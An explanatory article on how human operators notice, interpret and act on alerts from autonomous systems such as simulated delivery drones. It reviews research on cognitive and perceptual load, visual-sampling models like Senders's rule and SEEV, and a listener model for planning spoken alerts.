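# How Human Operators Take In Alerts from Autonomous Systems When Attention Is Limited

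## What an operator must do with an alert, and why some are lost

Drones, airliners, power plants and software agents do much of their work without anyone steering them, but a human operator usually monitors them. The operator, who may watch one system or several, has to notice problems and act on them. Because the systems produce more readings than one person can follow, designers add alerts. An alert is any signal that draws the operator's attention to a problem, such as a tone, a highlight on a screen or a spoken message. It helps only if the operator takes it in, and operators miss many alerts. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied why for decades, often with pilots. Designers of AI assistants now face the same problem, since a program that plans its own warnings can vary what it mentions and how much it leaves out.

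### Four drones and one voice

Most of the difficulty of handling alerts appears even in a small monitoring task. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked people to supervise four simulated delivery drones on a screen. Each drone has six readings: battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance and whether it has entered a no-fly zone. That makes 24 monitored quantities, called properties, such as the battery level of drone 3. A property becomes critical when its value enters a range that the designers consider dangerous. In *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation of much the same task, one example is a battery at 15% or below.

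The numbers on the display change every 2.25 seconds. During a scene of about 17 seconds, three or four properties turn critical, sometimes at once, and the operator has to click on each one. By design, nothing flashes or changes colour, so the operator can find a problem only by reading the right number at the right time or by understanding the voice that accompanies the display.

The voice can say only one thing at a time. A fully specified alert, such as "drone 3, battery low", refers to exactly one property and took 2.8 seconds on average to speak. An underspecified alert, such as "battery low", could refer to several properties and took 1.7 seconds. The 1.1-second difference is half as long as a reading lasts on this display.

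### From sound to action

Suppose drone 3's battery drops below its limit and the voice says "battery low". The operator must sense the sound, notice it, work out which property it refers to, remember that and act.

Sensing the alert is the most basic requirement. An audible alert has to reach the operator's ears and stand out from other sounds. Engine noise or a second alarm can mask it, and the operator can miss it if their headset is hanging around their neck.

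A sound can reach the ears and still go unnoticed, because attention selects some of what reaches the senses for fuller processing at the expense of the rest. An operator who is puzzling over drone 1's altitude may never become aware of the voice. Psychologists call it inattentional deafness when people miss a clearly audible sound in this way. It contributed to a fatal crash in 1972, when the pilots of an Eastern Airlines flight over the Everglades were trying to diagnose a landing-gear problem and were unaware of an audible alert that they were about to hit the ground. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, treats the crash as a case of cognitive tunnelling, in which people absorbed in one problem fail to notice important events.

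The operator must next work out what the alert means. "Battery low" could refer to four properties, one per drone, and a beep alone could refer to any of the 24. An operator who already expected trouble with drone 3's battery can go straight to it, but one who expected nothing has four numbers to check and may settle on the wrong one. Whether the short wording is enough therefore depends on the operator's prior awareness, which is what they know or expect before the alert arrives.

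The operator must then hold the message in working memory, the small store that keeps information available while people use it. Its contents fade within seconds or give way to newer material, and a spoken alert leaves nothing on the screen to reread. One participant in the drone task told Das and colleagues that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". According to *Executive Control*, people can leave a text display and return to it without loss, but sound usually pulls them away from their current task faster. A designer who chooses speech is therefore likely to get the operator's attention sooner, but risks the operator forgetting the message.

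An operator who has understood and remembered the alert can still act too late. Switching tasks takes time, and some delay remains even when people have warning of the switch. *Executive Control* reports delays of more than one second for pilots who moved between controlling and supervising two simulated unmanned aircraft. The operator may also put off the response and never come back to it. In Los Angeles in 1991, an air-traffic controller positioned a plane on an active runway, turned to other tasks and never moved it. Another plane was then cleared to land on the same runway, and several people died. That controller had not ignored an alert, but an operator who hears "drone 3, battery low" and decides to finish with drone 1 first can fail in the same way.

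These stages overlap, since people sometimes click before the voice has finished. Distinguishing them matters because a missed click looks the same whichever stage failed, but the remedies differ. Raising the volume may help an operator who did not hear the alert, but it will not help one who heard "battery low" and checked the wrong drone.

### Two kinds of load

The usual explanation for a missed alert, that the operator was overloaded, does not distinguish between cognitive load and perceptual load, which can have opposite effects. Cognitive load is the demand that current tasks place on working memory and the control of thought. Memorising a list of figures for a colleague while monitoring the drones creates a high cognitive load, though the display is no busier than before. Perceptual load is the amount of sensory detail the current task requires a person to process. It is high when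 an operator must pick out one slightly abnormal value among 24 changing numbers, even with nothing to memorise.

In a series of experiments on distraction, reported in *Load Theory of Selective Attention and Cognitive Control*, Lavie, Hirst and colleagues (2004) found that high perceptual load reduced interference from distractors, while a load on working memory, or the need to coordinate two tasks, increased it. They explain this with two mechanisms. Perception has a limited capacity, so when the relevant material uses all of it, people do not perceive the distractor. When capacity is left over, they do perceive it, and they have to keep the current goal in mind to stop it from affecting their behaviour. This second mechanism depends on working memory, so it weakens when working memory is busy.

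In laboratory studies, resisting distraction is a success, but it can cause an operator to miss an unexpected alert, which starts out as a distraction from the current task. According to this theory, an operator absorbed in a dense display is hard to interrupt, even with an important alert. When working memory is full, the sound of an alert may intrude more easily, but the operator may have no room to keep "drone 3" in mind while finishing something else. Laboratory results conflict on whether a demanding display also dulls hearing.

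### Situation awareness

Operators take in individual alerts to build situation awareness, the standard term for an operator's grasp of what is going on. The usual account comes from Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, and has three levels. At the first, the operator perceives the elements of the situation, for example that drone 3's battery reads 14%. At the second, the operator understands what the elements mean together, in this case that the charge is below the limit and the drone is far from its destination. At the third, the operator projects what will happen next, which is that the drone will come down before it arrives. Endsley presents attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness.

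The alert "Drone 3, battery low" supplies the first level of situation awareness (perception) and part of the second (comprehension), and the operator has to provide the rest. Models of operators often cover even less. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person watching four drones. It represents that person's knowledge as a list of believed values, one for each reading, and leaves the third level (projection) to future work.

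Results also depend on when researchers measure. Das and colleagues recorded clicks during each scene and afterwards asked which properties had been critical. The clicks and the answers often disagreed, and the study could not show whether people had forgotten what they knew or had never formed a fuller picture. An operator can respond correctly to every alert and still have little to tell the next shift.

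### How researchers raise and measure load

Experimenters usually raise cognitive load by adding a second task, such as remembering a string of digits. They can raise perceptual load by crowding the display, making the target resemble its neighbours, or asking for a finer judgement about the same picture. For example, judging which arm of a cross is slightly longer takes more perceptual work than judging which arm is green.

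A second task can also be used to measure how much of people's capacity the main task takes up. If they do worse at the second task when the main task gets harder, the main task is presumably taking up more of their capacity. But the second task also uses some of that capacity, and people may let their performance on one task slip to protect the other.

Rating scales are cheaper, and the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is by far the most common. It asks for ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a review by one of the scale's two creators, explains the scoring. Each person first goes through every pair of the six dimensions and picks the one that better fits their own idea of workload. There are fifteen pairs, and the number of times a dimension wins is its weight. The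 overall score is then

W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15,

where r is the rating on a dimension and w its weight. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. Across the 29 studies that compared the two versions, the shortcut turned out more sensitive in some, less in others and equal in others; as Hart puts it, "you can take your pick".

A more serious problem is that ratings are relative. The same task feels harder after an easy one, and people adjust how they use the scale to the tasks they have seen in the experiment. Hart thought a useful general "redline", a score above which load is too high, was still a long way off, though pooling the results of the hundreds of existing studies might help to find one. Ratings also don't always follow performance. A person can do well at a task that exhausts them, or find it exhausting to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens.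 A designer therefore cannot conclude from a score of 70 that the operator will miss the next alert.

Physiological measures of mental effort don't require a questionnaire. Pupils widen with effort, but they also widen in dimmer light, so the effect of a darkening display can be mistaken for that of a harder task. Brain recordings track changes from moment to moment, but blinks and muscle movements contaminate them, which is a problem when the operator moves around.

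These methods often do not rise and fall together, as they should if load were one quantity. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that counted 68 definitions of mental workload, the broader concept that the rating scales address. In their own experiment, they compared the NASA-TLX with a newer questionnaire and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either responded reliably to differences that matter to designers. Matthews and co-authors (2019) suggest that workload ratings may describe how operators see themselves and be only loosely related to brain activity or task performance. It is safer to judge a load experiment by the task it added and the errors that followed than by a claim that load was "high".

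### Which problem, when, and how fully

The designer of a warning system has to decide which problem to raise, when to raise it and how fully to describe it. These choices barely affect each other when there is one problem and plenty of time, but they conflict when several problems arrive together.

For example, in one scene from the drone task, four properties turn critical at the same instant: drone 1's altitude, drone 2's battery, drone 2's distance and drone 4's wind speed. A briefing has prepared the operator for all of them except the battery. The scene lasts seven update intervals of 2.25 seconds each. A fully specified alert takes three intervals, an underspecified alert two and a beep one. Three full alerts would need nine intervals, so they do not fit.

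Das and colleagues compared two ways to use the seven intervals. Their baseline announces problems in full, in the order they began. Here it starts with drone 1's altitude, which the operator already expects. It reaches drone 2's battery almost seven seconds after the danger began, when only one interval is left, enough for a beep. Their planning program starts with "drone 2, battery", the one problem the operator has no reason to expect, and then has time for "altitude" and "wind speed", so it raises three problems instead of two. Neither schedule includes drone 2's distance.

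Each choice in the second schedule depends on the others. The short altitude alert leaves time for the one about wind speed, but it works only because the operator expects the altitude problem. In their 2025 simulation paper, Das and colleagues argue for making all three decisions together because most earlier methods either fix the message and schedule its delivery or fix the timing and choose the content. Neither approach can account for the tradeoff between giving a detailed warning now and missing a warning later. Making the decisions together requires a listener model, which is the system's estimate of what the operator believes and how they will interpret an alert. If the operator has forgotten the briefing, the alert "altitude" leaves them with four numbers to check.

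More channels would not remove the conflict. A screen can highlight every critical property at once, but Klößner and colleagues warn that this can cause alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. They therefore penalize every highlight in their simulation, on the assumption that it takes attention from something else. Timing has to suit the person as well as the channel. *Executive Control* notes that people resume an interrupted task more quickly if they left it between steps, so a short delay can be worthwhile unless the problem is urgent, such as a failed rotor.

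### Kinds of evidence

The evidence behind advice on these decisions varies widely in kind and strength. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions about attention, but not whether any real operator meets them. Simulations can cover hundreds of scenes that nobody could stage with live operators, but the simulated person attends and forgets exactly as programmed. Laboratory experiments on attention can isolate a cause, but they usually use letters, shapes or tones that mean nothing to the participant, so the size of an effect may not carry over to a control room. Simulator studies with alarms are closer to the job and measure real misses, but participants know that they are in a study and that nobody will be hurt. The 2026 experiment on spoken alerts shows whether people can make sense of short alerts while a scene keeps changing, but it varied selection, timing and wording together,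 so a benefit can't be attributed to the wording alone. Records from systems in use show how many alerts arrive and what operators did when the stakes were real, but they seldom show whether an operator who did nothing had failed to hear the alert, misunderstood it or decided to ignore it.

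## Models of how operators divide their looking among instruments

An operator with 24 changing numbers on a screen can read only one or two at a time and has to keep choosing where to look next. In the 1950s and 1960s, the human-factors researcher John Senders worked out how often a person should look at each instrument on a panel. Many later models build on his work and treat the operator's attention as a distribution, with one weight for each monitored item. Most of them actually model where the eyes go, because researchers can film eye movements but not attention.

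### How often a dial needs a look

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, treat attention as a single channel that deals with one source at a time. While the operator looks elsewhere, the pointer on a dial moves and the operator's memory of it fades, so uncertainty about the dial grows until the operator has to look again. The rate of growth depends on the dial's bandwidth, the highest frequency in the pointer's movement, measured in cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). A high-bandwidth pointer swings faster than a low-bandwidth one.

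Senders took his rule from communication engineering. According to the sampling theorem, reconstructing a signal from separate samples takes at least two samples per cycle of its highest frequency. A dial with bandwidth W therefore needs 2W looks per second. The share of the operator's time that it takes up is

T = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C),

where A is the typical size of the pointer's swings, E the error the operator can accept, K the time a person needs to take in one bit of information and C a fixed time for moving the eyes. The part in brackets is the length of one look, which grows when the operator has to read the dial more finely.

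Suppose dial A has a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz and dial B has a bandwidth of 0.4 Hz. The operator needs to look at dial A every 5 seconds and dial B every 1.25 seconds. If the operator makes only these looks, four out of five go to dial B. Senders put the average look at an aircraft instrument at about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement. Looking at dial A then takes 8% of the operator's time and looking at dial B takes 32%, which leaves 60% free.

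The same figure implies a maximum of about 2.5 looks per second, so a panel whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 Hz keeps a person fully occupied. To read every new value on the drone display described earlier, whose 24 numbers change every 2.25 seconds, an operator would need more than ten looks per second.

The rule assumes that the operator wants to know each dial's value all the time. Most operators only need to know whether a pointer has crossed a limit, which takes fewer looks. Senders and colleagues point out that looking should still be proportional to bandwidth in that case, but only if all the dials swing equally widely and have equally distant limits. Their dials met both conditions, but a battery gauge and a wind gauge usually don't.

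### What the students did

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, review Senders's results before repeating his experiment. In the study he published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Their looking followed a straight line:

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W.

That is close to the predicted 2W. Senders then gave five high-school students six dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. Looking frequency again rose almost perfectly linearly with bandwidth, but with a much shallower slope, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The students looked at the fastest dial about 0.47 times per second, instead of the predicted 0.96, and at the slowest about 0.20 times per second, although 0.06 would have been enough.

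Part of this gap comes from how researchers count looks. If someone looks at dial B, then checks it again without looking away, a camera records one long glance. Senders and colleagues therefore multiply the expected rate by 1 − P, where P is the chance that the next look goes to the same dial. With only two dials, recorded glances must alternate, so a camera would record equal numbers for dials A and B even though B needs four times as many looks. For the six dials, the correction lowers the predicted slope from 2 to roughly 1.2, which is still about twice what the students showed. Senders also suspected that people forget slow dials and recheck them, and that they can read a pointer's speed as well as its position. Reading the speed would halve the number of looks they need but, as Eisma and colleagues note, it can't explain why four dials and six dials gave such different slopes.

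An equipment fault kept the fastest dial from moving for one student, which lightened that student's load. The rule doesn't predict how people use spare time. This student spread it almost evenly, giving each of the other five dials 0.2 to 0.3 extra looks per second, so the slowest dial got about six times as many looks as it needed. An operator with spare time may therefore divide their looking quite differently from one who is fully loaded.

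### Looking again sooner when the needle is near the limit

*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) distinguishes three models that Senders developed. In the periodic model, the operator looks at each dial at a fixed rate. In the random constrained model, the operator picks the next dial at random, with odds set by the dials' required sampling rates. In the conditional sampling model, the wait before the next look depends on what the operator saw last.

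The 1966 report works the conditional model out in detail. Let Y be the pointer's current distance from its average position, L the limit, σ the standard deviation of its movement and ρ the correlation between its position now and its position some seconds later. The best guess of the later position is ρY, and the uncertainty around that guess is σ√(1 − ρ²). The operator should look again when

ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L.

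The number n represents the risk the operator accepts; at n = 2, this is about a 2% chance that the pointer is already over the limit. Right after a look, ρ is close to 1 and the uncertainty is close to zero. As time passes, ρ falls and the uncertainty widens until it reaches the limit.

For example, if the limit is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds, an operator who sees the pointer at its average position can wait 4.1 seconds before looking again. An operator who sees it one standard deviation above average should look again after 0.4 seconds. The dial's bandwidth is the same in both cases, so looking at a fixed rate would be wasteful in the first case and dangerous in the second.

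Senders could not check whether people behave like this, because he had no record of where the pointers were at each look.

### What eye trackers confirmed and corrected

In 2018 Eisma and colleagues showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six dials with Senders's bandwidths, tracked their eyes 2,000 times per second and asked them to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. They found the same straight line with nearly the same slope, 0.61 in the first video a student saw and 0.68 in the last. These students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, whereas Senders had insisted ("No novices need apply") that his theory applied only to experienced people.

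Where operators looked depended on what the pointers were doing, not on a fixed schedule. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial whose pointer was near the threshold as at one whose pointer was 45 degrees away. Fast movement also drew their eyes. When the pointer of a normally slow dial moved quickly, they looked at that dial about as much as at the fast dials.

Layout also affected where people looked. When the two fastest dials sat in the middle of the panel, the slope was 1.00, and when both sat at corners, it was between 0.38 and 0.50. People looked too often at slow dials in the middle. Detection suffered only slightly, but it was poor throughout. Students caught about half of the crossings within half a second, and only 31% of those on the slowest dial.

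If novices produce Senders's line almost at once, they probably haven't learned the bandwidths. They may be reacting to movement in their peripheral vision. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this with 33 students, who did half of the trials through a round window that followed their gaze and hid every dial except the one they were looking at. With the window, fast-moving pointers no longer drew their gaze, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and the share of crossings they detected fell from 47% to 31%. Some learning did occur, since even with the window the students shifted their looking towards the faster dials within each one-minute trial. Hours of practice, which the experiment did not include, might have strengthened that shift.

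This result is worrying for designers because much of what looks like sensible planning by the operator depends on needles that visibly move. Peripheral vision picks up much less from a screen of digits, so operators may divide their looking less well there than Senders's results suggest.

### Adding importance, effort and conspicuousness

Bandwidth also doesn't measure how much an instrument matters. In an early study of 40 pilots during landings, Fitts and co-workers interpreted frequent looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that the pilots may have looked at those instruments often because their pointers moved fastest. Nobody had recorded the pointers' movements, so the data could not show which explanation was right.

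The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and co-workers put both influences into one model, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe the terms as additive, each with its own weight. The attractiveness of display i is

Aᵢ = s·Salienceᵢ − f·Effortᵢ + x·Expectancyᵢ + v·Valueᵢ.

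Salience is how much the display stands out from its surroundings. Effort is the distance the eyes have to travel to the display, and greater effort makes looking less likely. Expectancy is how often the operator expects something new there, which is what Senders called bandwidth. Value is the priority of the task the display serves, multiplied by how relevant the display is to that task.

About three times per second, the simulated eye either moves or stays where it is. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, explain that it does so in proportion to the attractiveness of the competing areas:

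Pᵢ = Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ).

In a hypothetical example, an operator has three displays and all weights are set to 1. The operator is looking at the altitude display, so looking there again takes no effort.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Chance of next look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Battery | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 30% |
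| Messages | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 20% |

The battery display has the highest value, but it changes rarely and does not stand out. If it starts to flash, its salience rises to 1.0, its score to 1.8, and its chance of getting the next look to 46%. The effort terms change after each eye movement because the eye has a new starting point, so modellers simulate thousands of movements to find how operators divide their looking in the long run.

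The simulated operator looks at only one thing at a time. The graded shares of looking come from adding up many such choices, so a good fit to SEEV does not show that people can attend to several displays at once.

With only its expectancy and value terms, SEEV can also serve as a standard for where people should look. Experts come closer to that standard than less skilled operators do. However, the four terms are hard to separate in practice. Eisma and colleagues observed in 2018 that fast-moving dials are also more conspicuous, and that people may assume they matter more.

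### From where people look to what they miss

An extended version, N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing), adds an alert. It predicts how attention is spread over displays, how likely the eye is to move between any two of them, and how many eye movements the operator makes before looking at a new signal (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2009, *N-SEEV*). The simulated eye scans as before, at about two looks per second. When an alert appears, with its own salience, expectancy and value, the program records how long the eye takes to reach it. If this takes more than 7.5 seconds, the alert counts as missed.

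In a simplified calculation, halving the chance that each look lands on an alert more than doubles how often the operator misses it. If the operator looks 15 times in 7.5 seconds and each look has an independent 10% chance of landing on the alert, the operator misses it 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). If the chance is 5%, the operator misses it 46% of the time.

Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011) report in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that the model accurately predicted how pilots divided their looking in a realistic cockpit simulator. It also predicted how miss rates and response times in an alert-detection task changed with how far the alert was from where the person was looking, how closely its colour matched its surroundings and how much flicker was nearby. They conclude that salience alone does not guarantee that an alert captures attention.

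Wickens and colleagues report that the 2009 version of the model accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how long pilots looked at each area in three simulations of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. For one laboratory experiment on changes in cockpit indicators, predicted and observed miss rates correlated above 0.95, but only after the researchers had chosen the model settings that fitted best.

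The researchers then tested the model on a harder problem, predicting how often pilots miss unexpected events such as an aircraft on the runway, using pooled results from 25 simulator studies. Pilots missed about a third of these events. They missed half of the events outside the window when the event was the session's first surprise, and 23% when something had already gone wrong. With a display that draws the flight path as a highway in the sky, they missed 55% of first surprises outside the window, compared with 33% without it. Across six conditions, the model's predicted miss rates correlated with the observed rates at 0.73. Four predictions were within 7 percentage points of the observed rate, and all were within 14.

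A correlation over six points is weak evidence, and the test was not fully independent. Wickens and colleagues say their only firm basis for the 7.5-second cut-off was that it fitted best, both in the earlier experiment and in this one. They also set by hand how strongly the display attracted attention. The model predicted the direction of all three comparisons correctly, but it underestimated the effect of surprise: the real difference between first and later surprises was well over twice the predicted one. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2016), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend such models for narrowing down possible display layouts, which is a more modest use than forecasting how many alerts a particular crew will miss.

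### Staying with the task at hand

An operator also has to choose among tasks, and an alert helps little if they notice it but carry on with what they were doing. The Strategic Task Overload Management model (STOM), which Wickens and colleagues set out in 2015, applies attractiveness to the tasks of people who have too much to do and can't do two things at once. At each step, the simulated operator either continues the current task or switches to one that is waiting. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or announced by a conspicuous reminder. The current task is also harder to leave if it is interesting or important.

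The model is based on 31 published experiments. In many of these, people chose between two tasks on each trial, with instructions to do both equally often and in random order. That should produce a switch half the time, but people switched about 40% of the time (95% confidence interval 38% to 42%), and all 25 separate estimates were below 50%. People also chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time. Evidence on the other attributes is limited to three studies of priority and one of interest, enough to suggest the direction of each effect but not its size.

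The 60% preference for staying is not enough to predict how long an operator will stay, because that also depends on the length of a step. Wickens and colleagues suggest 0.7 seconds, the shortest time that pilots spent on any task in one flight simulation. A 60% chance of staying at each step then gives an average stay of 1.75 seconds, before accounting for the attributes. By contrast, office workers in a study cited in *Executive Control* changed tasks about every three minutes. Most of the experiments behind the 60% figure involved choices made within a second or so, so the figure is not a reliable forecast for a control room.

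For the same reason, the 2015 paper could not predict how a person would divide their time between two tasks, such as an easy, dull one and a difficult, absorbing one. That prediction requires a weight for every attribute, and the experiments produced a usable weight only for difficulty. The paper does report a related test by Gutzwiller, in which people managing four tasks favoured a conspicuous, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. An operator may therefore respond to a loud but trivial alert before dealing with a serious problem.

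### Three things a share of attention can mean

When a model assigns 30% of the operator's attention to drone 3's battery, that figure could be the share of time spent looking at it, the probability that the operator looks at it next, or the probability that the operator understands the battery's state. These three quantities can differ widely for the same operator in the same minute.

In the two-dial example, dial A could be drone 3's battery and dial B drone 1's altitude. The operator looks at the battery once every 5 seconds and at the altitude four times as often, so the next look has a 20% chance of going to the battery. If the battery reading is small and takes 0.8 seconds to read, while the altitude takes 0.4 seconds, the battery receives a third of all looking time.

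Now suppose the operator is also rehearsing a list of figures for a colleague, so that when they look at "14%", the number registers only half of the time. If the battery stays critical for 10 seconds, they look at it twice and have a 75% chance of taking it in at least once, provided the two looks are independent. In the same 10 seconds they look at the altitude eight times and almost certainly take it in. The two chances add up to far more than 100% because the operator can take in both readings, or neither, whereas more time spent looking at one instrument leaves less for the other.

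Eye-tracking research gives some reason to take this gap seriously. Eisma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, just after a dial-watching trial, people could hardly remember the pointers' positions, though they had been looking at them throughout. They may have understood each pointer briefly and then forgotten it, so the finding does not prove that they looked without understanding. People can also monitor dials without looking directly at them. In a pilot run for the 2018 study, with larger dials and red thresholds, one participant did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen, so an eye tracker would have given every dial a share of zero.

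N-SEEV counts an alert as noticed once the operator's eye reaches it, so its miss rates leave out alerts that the operator looked at but did not take in. Gaze is an even poorer measure of understanding for spoken alerts, because an operator can understand "drone 3, battery low" while still looking at drone 1. It is also unclear whether understanding is reflected in the predicted gaze that designers use to train a system that highlights readings, or in the attention weights they compute from a spoken alert. To decide whether to repeat a warning, a system needs an estimate of how likely the operator is to have understood it, which cannot be obtained from looking time alone.

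## A listener model of alerts: graded and winner-take-all attention

In a 2025 simulation paper, Das and colleagues built a listener model, the dynamic Rational Speech Act model (d-RSA), that estimates how each alert changes the operator's beliefs. When the voice says "battery", the model calculates how likely the operator is to think of each drone's battery, turns those probabilities into attention, and then updates the operator's beliefs about each reading.

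A listener model can convert probabilities into attention in two ways. With graded attention, each property the alert could refer to gets attention in proportion to its probability. With winner-take-all attention, the most probable property gets all of it. Das and colleagues chose graded attention after looking at a dozen simulated scenes, without data from any operator. A planner that uses the wrong listener model will incorrectly estimate how much a short alert achieves.

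### What the simulated operator takes an alert to mean

In the Rational Speech Act framework, on which d-RSA builds, listeners interpret words by asking why a speaker would have chosen them. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who may use only one word says "blue". A listener who goes by literal meaning gives each blue object a 50% chance. A listener who thinks about the speaker gives the square 60% and the circle 40%, because someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. A listener with a strong enough reason to expect the circle will still choose it.

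The d-RSA listener also reasons about a speaker, but this literal speaker simply picks at random among all the alerts that could refer to the property it means. If the property is drone 3's battery and the possible alerts are "drone 3, battery", "battery" and a beep specific to that battery, the speaker picks each with a probability of 1/3. It never picks an alert that cannot refer to the property, such as "altitude".

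The listener then applies Bayes' rule. Let S(u | p) be the probability that the literal speaker uses alert u for property p, and let P(p) be the listener's prior, meaning how strongly they expect p to be the subject before they hear anything. The probability that the alert refers to p is

L(p | u) = S(u | p) × P(p) / Σ S(u | q) × P(q),

where the sum runs over all properties q. In the simplest version of the model, every one of the 24 properties has the same prior, 1/24. In the full version, the prior depends on what the operator currently believes about each reading and on which values count as dangerous. Das and colleagues kept these equations when they presented the model at a conference on autonomous agents in 2026.

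For the alert "battery", the speaker term S is equal for all four drones, because the vocabulary has the same kinds of alert for each drone's battery. S therefore cancels, and only the operator's prior for the four batteries, rescaled to add up to 1, distinguishes between the drones. The reasoning that favoured the blue square doesn't favour any drone here, because every property has a full name of its own.

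A real operator might infer more than the simulated listener does. The planner tends to leave out a drone's number when it predicts that the operator will infer it, so an operator who had noticed this pattern could treat a missing number as a hint that the alert concerns the problem they already expect. The simulated listener cannot make this inference because it reasons about the literal speaker, not the planner.

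### From meaning to belief

The model then converts L into an attention weight, a, for each property. The graded version sets a(p) equal to L(p | u). The winner-take-all version sets a to 1 for the property with the highest L and to 0 for the rest. Das and colleagues describe the weight as "the likelihood of the user attending to or understanding" a property. This description combines attention and understanding, though a user can attend to a property without understanding it.

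The operator's belief in the true value of a property then becomes

b_new = a + (1 − a) × b_old.

The operator's belief in any wrong value is multiplied by (1 − a), where a is the attention weight. The operator therefore knows the true value when a is 1 and keeps the old belief when a is 0.

This formula assumes that the operator correctly reads whatever they attend to. It also leaves out forgetting, so a belief can go out of date when the reading changes, but it never fades. Das and colleagues considered a more realistic update that multiplies the old belief's logit (the logarithm of its odds) by a memory factor at each step. With a factor of 0.8, for example, a belief of 0.84 that receives no new evidence would fall to 0.66 after four steps, or nine seconds on the drone display. They set this version aside because it needs several settings that are hard to estimate. The simpler formula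 is too optimistic for an operator who forgets each alert as the next one arrives.

Finally, the model computes a reward at each step by adding up the operator's belief in the true value of every property that is critical at that moment. Knowing that a healthy rotor is healthy adds nothing to the reward. A planner can use these rewards to compare whole sequences of alerts, as Das and colleagues did in 800 simulated scenes.

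### One alert, two operators

In this example, each battery is either low or fine. The operator's belief that the battery is low is 0.6 for drone 3, 0.2 for drone 2, and 0.1 each for drones 1 and 4. The voice says "battery". A simple way to get the prior is to divide each belief by the sum of all four. The beliefs already add up to 1, so L has the same values.

Suppose that drones 3 and 2 both have low batteries. With graded attention, the belief about drone 3 rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the belief about drone 2 rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. With winner-take-all attention, the operator becomes certain about drone 3 and learns nothing about drone 2. The reward is 1.20 in both cases.

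| Which batteries are low | Graded: drone 3 | Graded: drone 2 | Graded: reward | Winner-take-all: drone 3 | Winner-take-all: drone 2 | Winner-take-all: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones 3 and 2 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Drone 3 only | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Drone 2 only | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

*Belief that each battery is low after the alert "battery", and the resulting reward.*

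The tie in the top row is a coincidence. With starting beliefs of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, graded attention would do better, at 1.35 to 1.30. With starting beliefs of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, winner-take-all attention would do better, at 1.30 to 1.26.

In the other two rows, winner-take-all attention does better than graded attention when the operator expects the right drone and worse when they expect the wrong one. If exactly one battery is low and the operator's beliefs are well calibrated, so that the low battery is drone 3's in 60% of cases and so on, winner-take-all attention averages 0.66 and graded attention 0.61. An operator who goes straight to the most likely battery therefore does better on average, but does worse on problems they did not expect, which is when they most need an alert.

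The model also leaves out what an operator can learn from the alert itself. In the example, the alert changes beliefs only by directing attention to the display, but someone who trusts the voice would learn from hearing "battery" even with their eyes shut. If the four beliefs are independent, the operator starts out 74% sure that at least one battery is low. A truthful alert makes that certain, which raises the belief about drone 3 from 0.60 to 0.81 and the belief about drone 2 from 0.20 to 0.27. It also raises the beliefs about the healthy batteries of drones 1 and 4 from 0.10 to about 0.13, whereas graded attention lowers them to 0.09. The model therefore misses one way a short alert could send an operator to a drone that has nothing wrong with it.

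### Why the designers chose graded attention

Das and colleagues explain their choice of graded attention in the appendix to the 2025 paper. They reviewed 12 early trials by eye and judged winner-take-all attention "overly restrictive" because the simulated users lost all information about secondary properties, even when an ambiguous alert conveyed something useful about them. This made the planner too conservative in its choice of messages. Graded attention retained all the listener's probabilities and needed no extra settings.

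These are sensible reasons for a modelling decision, but they concern how the planner behaved, not how people pay attention. If operators really ignore every meaning except the most likely one, a planner that accounts for this is accurate, even if its messages look conservative.

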